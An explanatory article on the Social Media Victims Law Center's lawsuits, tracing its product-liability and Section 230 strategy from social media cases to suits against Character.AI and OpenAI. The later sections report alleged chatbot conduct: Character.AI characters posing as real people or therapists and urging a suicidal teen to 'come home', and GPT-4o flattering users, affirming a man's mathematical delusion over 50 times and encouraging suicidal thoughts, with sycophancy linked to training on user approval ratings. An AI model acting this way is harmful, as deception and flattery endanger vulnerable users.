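# Matthew Bergman, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots

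## From asbestos to social media: the firm and its legal theory

Matthew P. Bergman is an American lawyer who sued asbestos companies for about thirty years before turning to technology companies. In 2021 he founded the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that represents families who blame social media platforms or AI chatbots for harm to their children. In October 2024 the firm and the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed what the SMVLC calls the world's first lawsuit against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide. Seven suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November 2025. Bergman's firm had developed the legal argument behind these cases in its earlier suits against Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A jury trial in one of the social media suits has since shown which parts of that argument a judge and jury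 accepted.

### The firm

The Social Media Victims Law Center says the trigger was the Facebook Files, internal company documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Bergman thought he recognised a pattern from his asbestos work, in which companies understood a danger but put profit first. The documents were also useful to a lawyer with his background, because they showed the company's own researchers discussing harm to teenagers. Suits over dangerous products often depend on what the maker knew and when.

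Bergman's colleagues Laura Marquez-Garrett and Glenn Draper have leading roles at the firm. Marquez-Garrett works directly with the families, whose cases include drug sales to minors through social platforms. Draper, who comes from complex litigation, develops the legal claims. The firm lists nine lawyers and says it represents nearly 2,000 families, which is feasible because the claims are similar and share much of their evidence. It works on contingency, taking a share of any money a case brings in and charging the client nothing otherwise. The firm also credits Bergman with recovering over a billion dollars for injured clients. That total covers his whole career, so it doesn't show how much the technology suits have recovered. All these figures come from the firm, which is advertising for clients.

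### Product liability in outline

Product liability law holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the injuries it causes. An injured person who sues for negligence must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the maker is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was.

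In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, who presides over California's coordinated social media lawsuits, explained the origins of strict liability. American courts developed it for an economy of mass production, in which buyers no longer knew the craftsman, often had no contract with the manufacturer, and could seldom prove what had gone wrong in the design or the factory. Judges reasoned that the manufacturer was better placed to prevent the injury and to insure against it. They excluded services because a customer usually deals with a service provider directly and can sue for negligence.

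A product can be defective in several ways. If a worker fits one car's brakes badly, that car has a manufacturing defect. If every car of the model has brakes that are too weak, the model has a design defect. A maker can also be liable for failure to warn if it did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about.

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff may use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. A blender that explodes would fail this test. Under the risk-benefit test, jurors ask whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Sewing shears can injure a child, but they have to be sharp to cut cloth, so most people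 would accept the risk. The social media plaintiffs prepared for this test by listing 22 alternative designs, including real age checks, limits on session length and a feed that ends.

### Section 230, and why the firm attacks design

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, so a parent who sues a platform over a stranger's video usually loses at the outset. Makers of ordinary products have no equivalent protection. Congress passed Section 230 partly to undo a New York decision that had held a service liable for its users' messages because it deleted some offensive posts and left others up.

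The firm responds by suing over things the company built itself. It follows *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. Parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over the filter. The appeals court let the case proceed because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing anything its users posted.

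Suppose a thirteen-year-old is awake at one in the morning watching videos that glorify extreme dieting. Section 230 bars her parents from claiming that the platform should have removed the videos, since deciding what to take down is a publisher's job. But Kuhl held that it does not bar a claim over features the company could change without deleting any videos, such as an endless feed, autoplay that can't be turned off, and notifications sent at night to bring her back.

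The claim that the recommendation system detected the girl's interest in dieting and kept serving her more of it is difficult because it lies between those two. Much of the harm comes from what the videos say, even though the claim sounds like a complaint about design. If the same feed had been full of puppies, the lost sleep and the compulsion might well have remained, but the eating disorder probably would not. Kuhl did not clear this kind of claim. She distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Dyroff*, from her own. In *Dyroff*, Section 230 protected a website whose algorithms had steered a man towards drug-related groups before he died of fentanyl poisoning. She also wrote that claims about directing children to harmful videos would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law on recommendations is still unsettled, since the Social Media Victims Law Center lists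 among its milestones a 2024 appeals court ruling that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithm.

The companies have a serious objection to this approach. They argue that nobody becomes addicted to an empty feed, so the posts must be part of any explanation of the harm. Kuhl accepted that a jury might see it that way, but she pointed out that courts have repeatedly refused to extend Section 230 to every injury that would not have happened without someone's post. The test is whether the duty the plaintiff relies on would require the company to police posts. On free speech, she borrowed an illustration from an older case about a book on mushrooms whose readers had fallen ill. The court there had distinguished the paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets from the poems themselves, and Kuhl likened the platform's design features to the paper and print. The comparison works well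 for a notification at one in the morning but is less convincing for a ranking system, which chooses the posts a user sees.

No other user writes a chatbot's replies, so its maker has a weaker basis for invoking Section 230 than a social media company does, although the maker can still argue that the replies are protected speech.

### The October 2023 ruling

Kuhl was ruling on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. The case was a coordinated proceeding, in which California puts similar lawsuits from several counties before one judge. The defendants were the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. She ruled on nine of the 13 claims in the plaintiffs' 300-page master complaint.

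| Claim | Outcome | Kuhl's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Rejected | The platforms are not "products" |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Rejected | Same |
| Negligent design, as product liability | Rejected | Same |
| Negligent failure to warn, as product liability | Rejected | Same |
| Negligence | Proceeds | The companies owe users ordinary care in designing and running the platforms |
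| Negligent undertaking, over age checks | Rejected | No allegation that weak checks made children less safe than no checks, or that families relied on them |
| Fraudulent concealment and misrepresentation, against Meta | Proceeds on concealment | Plaintiffs alleged that Meta hid research on harm, but not that they had relied on its executives' public assurances |
| Negligent concealment and misrepresentation, against Meta | Rejected | California does not recognise negligent concealment |
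| Negligence per se, based on a privacy statute | Rejected | The statute rules out private suits of this kind |

So the firm's signature theory, product liability, failed in its pure form. Kuhl said that applying it to platforms was like forcing "a four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole. Kuhl observed that a platform is not tangible and does not resemble electricity or printed flight charts, which California courts have treated as products. Because each user gets a different experience, which the algorithm keeps adjusting, both design-defect tests are hard to apply. A grandmother wants pictures of her grandchildren, a business wants customers, and a teenager wants comments on her photographs, so it is unclear whose expectations or benefits a jury should measure.

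The negligence claim survived because of a much older principle that people must take ordinary care in managing their property. Kuhl drew on a recent case about a pedestrian who tripped over a badly parked rental scooter. The rental company owed a duty of care to passers-by, and she reasoned that a platform likewise owes one to its users. The companies warned that liability for addiction would have no natural limit. Kuhl responded by pointing to the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies had deliberately manipulated children, knowing the likely result, so that heavy use by minors was a "feature" rather than an accident.

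The change from strict liability to negligence made the families' case harder, because they now had to prove that the companies had been careless. That required evidence of what the companies knew. The complaint already drew on Meta's internal research, including a finding that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

### The 2026 Los Angeles verdict

In November 2025 Kuhl refused to decide the first test case without a trial, again rejecting the Section 230 and First Amendment defences (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*). The plaintiff was K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Bergman's firm represented her, but her lead attorney was the trial lawyer Mark Lanier. Snap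 settled days before the trial and TikTok settled on the morning jury selection was due to start, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the remaining defendants. Both settlements were for undisclosed sums, and neither is a finding of fault.

On 25 March 2026, their ninth day of deliberations, the jurors found both companies liable. Good Morning America reported that they answered yes to every question on negligence and failure to warn, each time by ten votes to two. They awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent. After finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, they added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The damages totalled $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million.

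The jury found negligence, including negligent failure to warn. Kuhl had removed strict product liability from the litigation in 2023 but left open whether a failure-to-warn claim could rest on ordinary negligence, and that claim went to the jury. The Social Media Victims Law Center says the result "validated" its product liability strategy. The firm's separation of design from content did hold up before a jury, but the jurors never had to decide whether an app is a product, so "validated" overstates the result for product liability itself. Whether an app is a product came up again in the chatbot cases, beginning with *Garcia*, the firm's 2024 suit against Character.AI.

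On 9 June, Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of what she had viewed there. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Bergman said that Section 230 "is no longer a safe harbor" for companies that make deliberate, harmful design choices. One trial judge's ruling cannot establish that, because it does not bind other courts. Meta also maintains that the plaintiffs' theory is an improper way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

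Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. Both will present their arguments in later filings. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) noted that the outcome could influence thousands of similar suits. In the parallel federal litigation, Meta sought an early appellate ruling on Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed that appeal as premature on 10 August. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court did not rule on the merits. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, ending a trial in a case that state attorneys general, not Bergman's firm, had brought.

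## The Character.AI cases, 2024 to 2026

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Sewell had used Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies on which people talk with AI characters, some based on figures from fiction. The social media suits concerned how companies deliver posts that other people write, but Character.AI's software composed its own replies. Garcia's lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, argued that the app was a defective product, a theory Kuhl had rejected for social media a year earlier. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. The parties settled before trial, and in October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy.

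### What Garcia alleged

Sewell started using the app soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and Garcia says his mental health declined quickly. No court ever tested her account, which her co-counsel summarise in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The summary describes lost sleep, trouble at school and growing isolation. Characters sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with other women. When he mentioned suicide, the lawyers allege, no meaningful safeguard took effect and the character kept returning to the subject. He died on 28 February 2024, just after a character told him to "come home" to her.

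In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), Garcia attributed the messages to how the company built and sold the app. She alleged that it deliberately made the characters seem human, advertising them as "AIs that feel alive", and that it exposed minors to sexualised conversations while marketing the app as suitable for children under 13. She also alleged that some characters insisted they were real people and that others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also blamed the chatbots' memory, which she said captures a psychiatric profile of a child. She claimed that a safer design would have cost little or nothing extra. This allegation matters wherever a jury has to weigh a design's risks against its benefits.

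Garcia wanted changes to the app as well as damages. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*, she asked the court to order content filters, limits on using children's data to train models, and warnings that the app is unsuitable for minors. Anticipating a Section 230 defence, she argued that the law does not cover the app because it produces its own content. She also disaffirmed any user agreement Sewell had accepted, as the law generally allows for a minor's contracts, so that the company could not hold her to its terms.

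The table below lists her legal claims and how Conway later ruled on them. Negligence per se means that violating a protective statute counts as carelessness in itself.

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | The app was not reasonably safe for minors or ordinary customers | Proceeds, for defects in the app itself |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | The company hid dangers from children and parents | Proceeds: Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known |
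| Negligence | The company failed to take ordinary care in its dealings with minors | Proceeds: releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
| Negligence per se | The defendants broke laws against the sexual abuse or solicitation of minors | Proceeds: whether text chats can count as simulated sex was a question for later |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters posed as real people and as licensed therapists | Proceeds |
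| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from subscription fees and Sewell's data | Proceeds |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants knowingly aimed a dangerous technology at children | Dismissed: the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough |
| Wrongful death, survivorship and loss of filial consortium | Garcia sought damages for the death, for Sewell's own claims and for the loss of her child's companionship | Proceeds |

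### Why she sued the founders and Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character Technologies, had been engineers at Google, where De Freitas led the team behind LaMDA, an early chatbot model. Garcia's complaint draws on press reports that Google refused to release an earlier version because it did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles, and that Google turned down their proposal to build the technology into Google Assistant. The pair left Google in November 2021 and launched Character.AI the following September.

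Garcia alleged that all the defendants understood that Shazeer and De Freitas had to leave Google because its own rules impeded the product. She alleged this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something the client believes but cannot yet prove. The business ties that followed are better documented. In May 2023 the start-up partnered with Google Cloud for computing infrastructure. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's models and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and several colleagues. Garcia argued that Google had contributed so much money, staff and technology that it was in effect a co-creator of the app.

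Google rejects this. A spokesperson told Law360 that the two companies are entirely separate and that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

### Conway's order: the app as a product

Conway ruled on an amended complaint on 21 May 2025. She noted that courts had split on whether virtual platforms are products, and that they generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. Law360 reported that she held Character.AI to be a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Kuhl had declined to go even that far under California law. Conway was applying Florida law, and neither ruling binds the other judge.

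Missing age checks are an easy case under this test. A company can check ages at sign-up without changing what any character says, so the allegation concerns the app. Conway pointed to the lack of age authentication and reporting tools.

The message telling Sewell to "come home" is a harder case. The ruling excludes claims over expressions within the app, so Garcia could not sue over the harm from that sentence alone. She could still use it as evidence of a defect, arguing that the company designed a character that could act as a 14-year-old's lover, put nothing in place to interrupt the conversation when he mentioned suicide, and so made such messages likely. Conway accepted this kind of reasoning, writing that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

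However, much of a chatbot's design consists of decisions about what it will say. Instagram can stop sending notifications at night without changing any posts, but a company that makes a companion character less romantic changes the character's words. The law professor Eric Goldman criticized the order for this reason in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He called the line between the app's defects and its ideas "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about a character's personality, but the distinction holds for age checks and limits on session length, which don't change the dialogue.

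Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment categorically prohibits the government from requiring them online. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The prohibition is therefore no longer categorical, though the decision does not settle what a court may require of a chatbot app.

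### Conway's order: speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. They compared the app's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which courts have protected. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, explains that Conway let the defendants rely on their users' right to receive speech. This argument was slightly odd, since the user in this case was a boy whom the app had allegedly harmed. Goldman suspects the defendants chose it to avoid taking a position on whether they are the publisher of a chatbot's words, which could hurt them in other cases, such as a defamation suit.

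Conway then said she was "not prepared" to hold that the app's output is speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had named other protected media without explaining how a language model's output resembles them in the ways that matter.

Several accounts wrongly described this as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said as much about the company's language models, and the legal news service Mealey's, in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds, Speech Protections Don't Apply* (2025), reported that the outputs "are not protected speech". Tech Justice Law, Garcia's co-counsel, goes further and says Conway concluded that the outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

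These accounts are wrong, because Conway did not rule that chatbot output isn't speech. She said only that she was not prepared to hold that it is, which left her free to return to the question with more evidence and better briefing. A ruling that it isn't speech would also have been hard to reconcile with her recognition of users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. The order gave Garcia a limited victory on this point, since the free-speech defence did not end her case early. It did not resolve the wider dispute over whether chatbot output deserves protection.

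### Conway's order: Google

Garcia had two theories against Google, and both survived. The first was that Google supplied a defective component, the language model. A company that supplies a defective part can be liable for injuries the finished product causes. Conway relied on the allegations that the model was invented and first built at Google, that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and that the integration made the app defective.

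The second theory was that Google aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing, which requires that Google knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Conway cited an allegation that Google employees had worried, before the founders left, that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text as support for knowledge. She cited the cloud services as the help. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding terrorists who used its ordinary service. Conway thought Google's position was different because Google sold to sophisticated customers and tailored its service to the start-up.

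Goldman warns that the component theory could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for whatever its customers build with it. He also doubts the inference about knowledge, because Google or the start-up might have fixed the problems after 2021. This is a fair point about what Garcia would have had to prove at trial, but Conway could not yet consider evidence of such fixes. Legal Newsline reported that she did dismiss the claims against Alphabet, Google's parent company.

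### The limits of the ruling

Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death or that Google helped to build it. Law360 reported that the court saw "sufficient evidence" of Google's contribution, but Conway had only allegations before her. In the same article, Bergman called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a maker of component parts, but added that the court "did not pick winners or losers" and had only allowed the case to continue.

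Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to allow an immediate appeal. She refused in July 2025, partly because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, MLex reported in *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

### The later suits and the ban for minors

On 9 December 2024, seven weeks after the first case, two Texas families filed the second, a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), against the same five defendants. J.F., a 17-year-old, had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time, and his family alleges that the chatbot replied with sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other family alleges that the app exposed their daughter, B.R., to sexualised conversations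 from the age of nine. Neither child had died, so the Texas case tested the product theory on other kinds of injury.

In September 2025 Bergman's firm filed further suits in Colorado and New York. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, brought one of them. The New York case concerned a girl who survived a suicide attempt.

Character Technologies was meanwhile changing the app. According to Garcia's complaint, it had stopped describing the app as appropriate for children under 13 around August 2024. By the time of Conway's order, the company was listing changes that included a separate language model for users under 18, information for parents, notices about time spent on the app, clearer disclaimers, and pop-up messages directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. On 29 October 2025, it said that it would stop under-18s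 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November and would limit their chat time until then.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the ban to both the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Because these pressures coincided, the timing doesn't show how much the suits contributed. The ban was also narrower than some headlines suggested. It ended open-ended chat for minors but not their access to the app, as the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) pointed out in a suit filed in January 2026. It also protects minors only if the company can tell who is a minor, so Garcia's allegation about age checks remains relevant.

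### Settlement

In January 2026 the parties told the courts that they had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and the firm's suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. The agreement covered Character Technologies, Google and the founders. The parties did not disclose the terms, including how much the families received, who paid or whether the companies promised any changes to the app. The settlement is not a finding of fault.

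After an agreement in principle, the parties still have to sign final terms, and a judge usually has to approve them if the injured person is a child. The case then normally ends with a dismissal with prejudice, which stops the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. By settling, Garcia gave up the chance of a jury verdict on whether the app was defective, but she also avoided a trial and an appeal in which she might have lost the ruling she had won.

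On 13 August 2026, another law firm, Gibbs Mura (2026), announced a suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression, self-harm and sexual exploitation.

### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and gave litigation as one of several causes. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quoted the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators. It planned to sell the business, and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the app down if no suitable buyer appeared.

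Under US bankruptcy law, the filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. A family that has not settled becomes a creditor and must file a claim for a share of whatever money is left. Lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. The family can still have a federal district court, rather than the bankruptcy judge, try a claim for injury or wrongful death. But winning would only set the size of the claim, and the company might be able to pay just a fraction of it.

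The sale matters because the new owner may not inherit the old company's liabilities. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law permits. If the judge approves such a sale, creditors can generally collect only from the proceeds, not from the buyer. Forty states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). Lawyers for a child identified as A.D. also filed a statement. The judge indicated that he would overrule the objections, but the final rules left out a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The omission could help families who did not know they had to object.

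*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the first bid at $24.7 million. Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, that makes about $45 million for all the creditors, and the company listed more than 200 parties to notify. The Los Angeles jury awarded K.G.M. $6 million in a case that did not involve a death, and seven or eight awards of that size would use up the whole sum.

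Google is not bankrupt, and the halt on lawsuits does not normally protect other defendants, although a bankruptcy court can extend it in unusual cases. A family with a pending or future suit could therefore still pursue Google or the founders. The family would have to rely on the component and aiding theories, which Conway allowed past the first stage but nobody has proved. The families who settled in January may be safer, depending on terms they have not made public. If Character Technologies still owed a family money on 12 October, that family would be a creditor too. The filing would not cancel any payment Google had promised.

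The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running for existing users, with their characters and chat histories, but will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

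## The ChatGPT cases, 2025 to 2026

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California state courts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from survivors who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong or in danger.

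| User | Age | Alleged harm | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Delusional disorder, death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Delusional disorder, death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Delusional disorder, death by suicide | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Delusional disorder, death by suicide | Los Angeles |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
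| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusional disorder | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |

These details come from the firms' petition to join the cases, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The petition gives Enneking's age as 26 in one place and 32, which is Madden's age, in another.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, before Bergman's firm had sued the company over a death. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Edelson PC, another plaintiffs' firm, filed the case with the Tech Justice Law Project, which has since left it. Edelson (2026) describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI.

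### The alleged defects in GPT-4o

The seven suits describe the same defects. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) sets them out in detail.

GPT-4o had a persistent memory, which saved details from one conversation for use in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default and expanded it in April 2025. Brooks's lawyers allege that the memory stored his values and beliefs, shaped replies to suit them, and carried delusional themes from one conversation into the next. Their complaint confusingly quotes a definition of something else, a model's tendency to reproduce text from its training data.

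The lawyers also object to the model's human-like manner. They say its use of the first person and phrases such as "I'm here for you" encouraged people to treat it as a friend or therapist.

OpenAI's own statements support the allegation of sycophancy more than any other. In April 2025 the company said an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", and it withdrew the update. It said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on approval can teach a model to agree. But the update cannot explain every case, because OpenAI released it in late April, after Adam Raine had died, and withdrew it before Brooks's troubles began in May. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic even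 without it.

GPT-4o also often ended a reply with a question or an offer of more help. The lawyers say this prolonged conversations that should have stopped. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, so prolonging them could also make them less safe.

Finally, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did too little safety testing. According to the complaint, Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into a week. But the team whose work was compressed assessed catastrophic risks, so a longer review by that team might not have caught emotional dependence. The plaintiffs have a stronger point about method. They infer from a later OpenAI document that the company tested GPT-4o on single prompts. The model scored 100 per cent in a category covering self-harm instructions, but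 a model can pass that test and still respond badly after hundreds of messages.

According to Futurism, the Raines allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI's guidelines from 2022 into 2024 encouraged ChatGPT to decline some sensitive requests outright.

### Brooks: from a question about pi to a lawsuit

Allan Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and recipes since 2023. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi. His lawyers allege that when he then shared his own thoughts about mathematics, ChatGPT called them revolutionary, named his theory "chronoarithmics" and told him that it could break the encryption protecting global payments.

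According to the complaint, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the discovery was real. When he reported that his brother suspected mania, it told him that he was neither manic nor delusional. He allegedly spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day, and emailed warnings that it had helped draft to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

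He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This helps his case because it suggests that a chatbot could have given a safer answer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Gemini was responding to a fresh account of the theory, without weeks of earlier conversation.

Brooks says the episode damaged his career, reputation, finances and relationships. His lawyers make five legal claims. They argue that GPT-4o was defective because of its memory, flattery and missing safeguards, and that OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependence. They plead each argument under both strict liability and negligence. In the fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, Brooks seeks a refund of his subscription and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT.

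The lawyers argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted lyrics, so OpenAI knew how to stop a response. Delusions are harder to recognise than songs, since many people with odd mathematical ideas are mentally well. But the complaint cites an outside investigator who ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations. The classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 per cent of over 200 messages from ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI's tools could have detected the pattern, although the investigator noted that the rate varied between conversations.

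The complaint mistakenly refers to the loss of "her job and apartment" and once calls Brooks "Allan Madden", apparently because the lawyers reused text from Hannah Madden's suit. These mistakes are easy to correct, but the description of Brooks's injuries in the legal claims is less reliable than the account of events before it.

### Shamblin: a death and the criminal law

Zane Shamblin's parents base their case on the same features. In Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, their lawyers allege that GPT-4o kept track of his past conversations, mirrored his emotions and responded with affection, which drew him away from his family. They say ChatGPT then encouraged his suicidal thoughts, including during a final, hours-long conversation. The parents bring the same strict liability and negligence claims as Brooks and add one for wrongful death.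 They argue that safer responses and an effective way to stop the conversation would have interrupted this course of events.

All four death cases also cite California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. The families use the statute in these civil suits to support a claim of negligence per se.

The word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, and a California appeals court held that the statute requires active, intentional participation in the events leading to a suicide. ChatGPT was much more closely involved than a recording, because it responded to one person about his own situation. But the law does not treat software as having intentions, so the families need to attribute an intention to OpenAI or Altman. Knowing that a product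 might encourage some users to harm themselves is not the same as intending it to.

The Shamblins also allege involuntary manslaughter, which covers deaths caused by extreme carelessness and requires no intent to kill. Laura Marquez-Garrett of Bergman's firm argued that if a human being had sent the messages, "there would be a manslaughter investigation at the very least", according to IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. The comparison conveys how troubling the alleged messages were, but a human sender would have known what he was writing and to whom. The case against OpenAI depends on what its staff knew about the risks when they released and maintained the model.

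### A general-purpose assistant used by adults

Much of Megan Garcia's case concerned a company exposing children to companion characters. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and six of the seven users in the November suits were adults. Irwin worked in cybersecurity, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025). Amaurie Lacey, the only minor, first used ChatGPT for help, Fortune reported.

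This makes the cases harder. Age checks and bans for minors would not have protected Shamblin or Brooks. Garcia cancelled her son's contract because he was a minor, which an adult generally cannot do. ChatGPT's usefulness also counts in its favour under the risk-benefit test. The plaintiffs can respond that the jury should weigh the features being challenged rather than ChatGPT as a whole, and that an assistant could still draft emails if it flattered people less.

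ChatGPT's general-purpose design helps the plaintiffs on one point. Someone who opens a companion app at least expects an emotional conversation, but Brooks says he had no reason to expect danger from software he used for recipes. That supports both his failure-to-warn claim and his case under the consumer-expectations test.

### The coordinated proceeding

On 14 November 2025, Bergman's firm and its co-counsel asked for a coordinated proceeding covering their seven suits and the Raines' suit. They argued that all eight involved the same model, defendants and alleged defects, and that separate judges might reach conflicting decisions on questions no appeals court had settled. They estimated that preparing for trial would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts.

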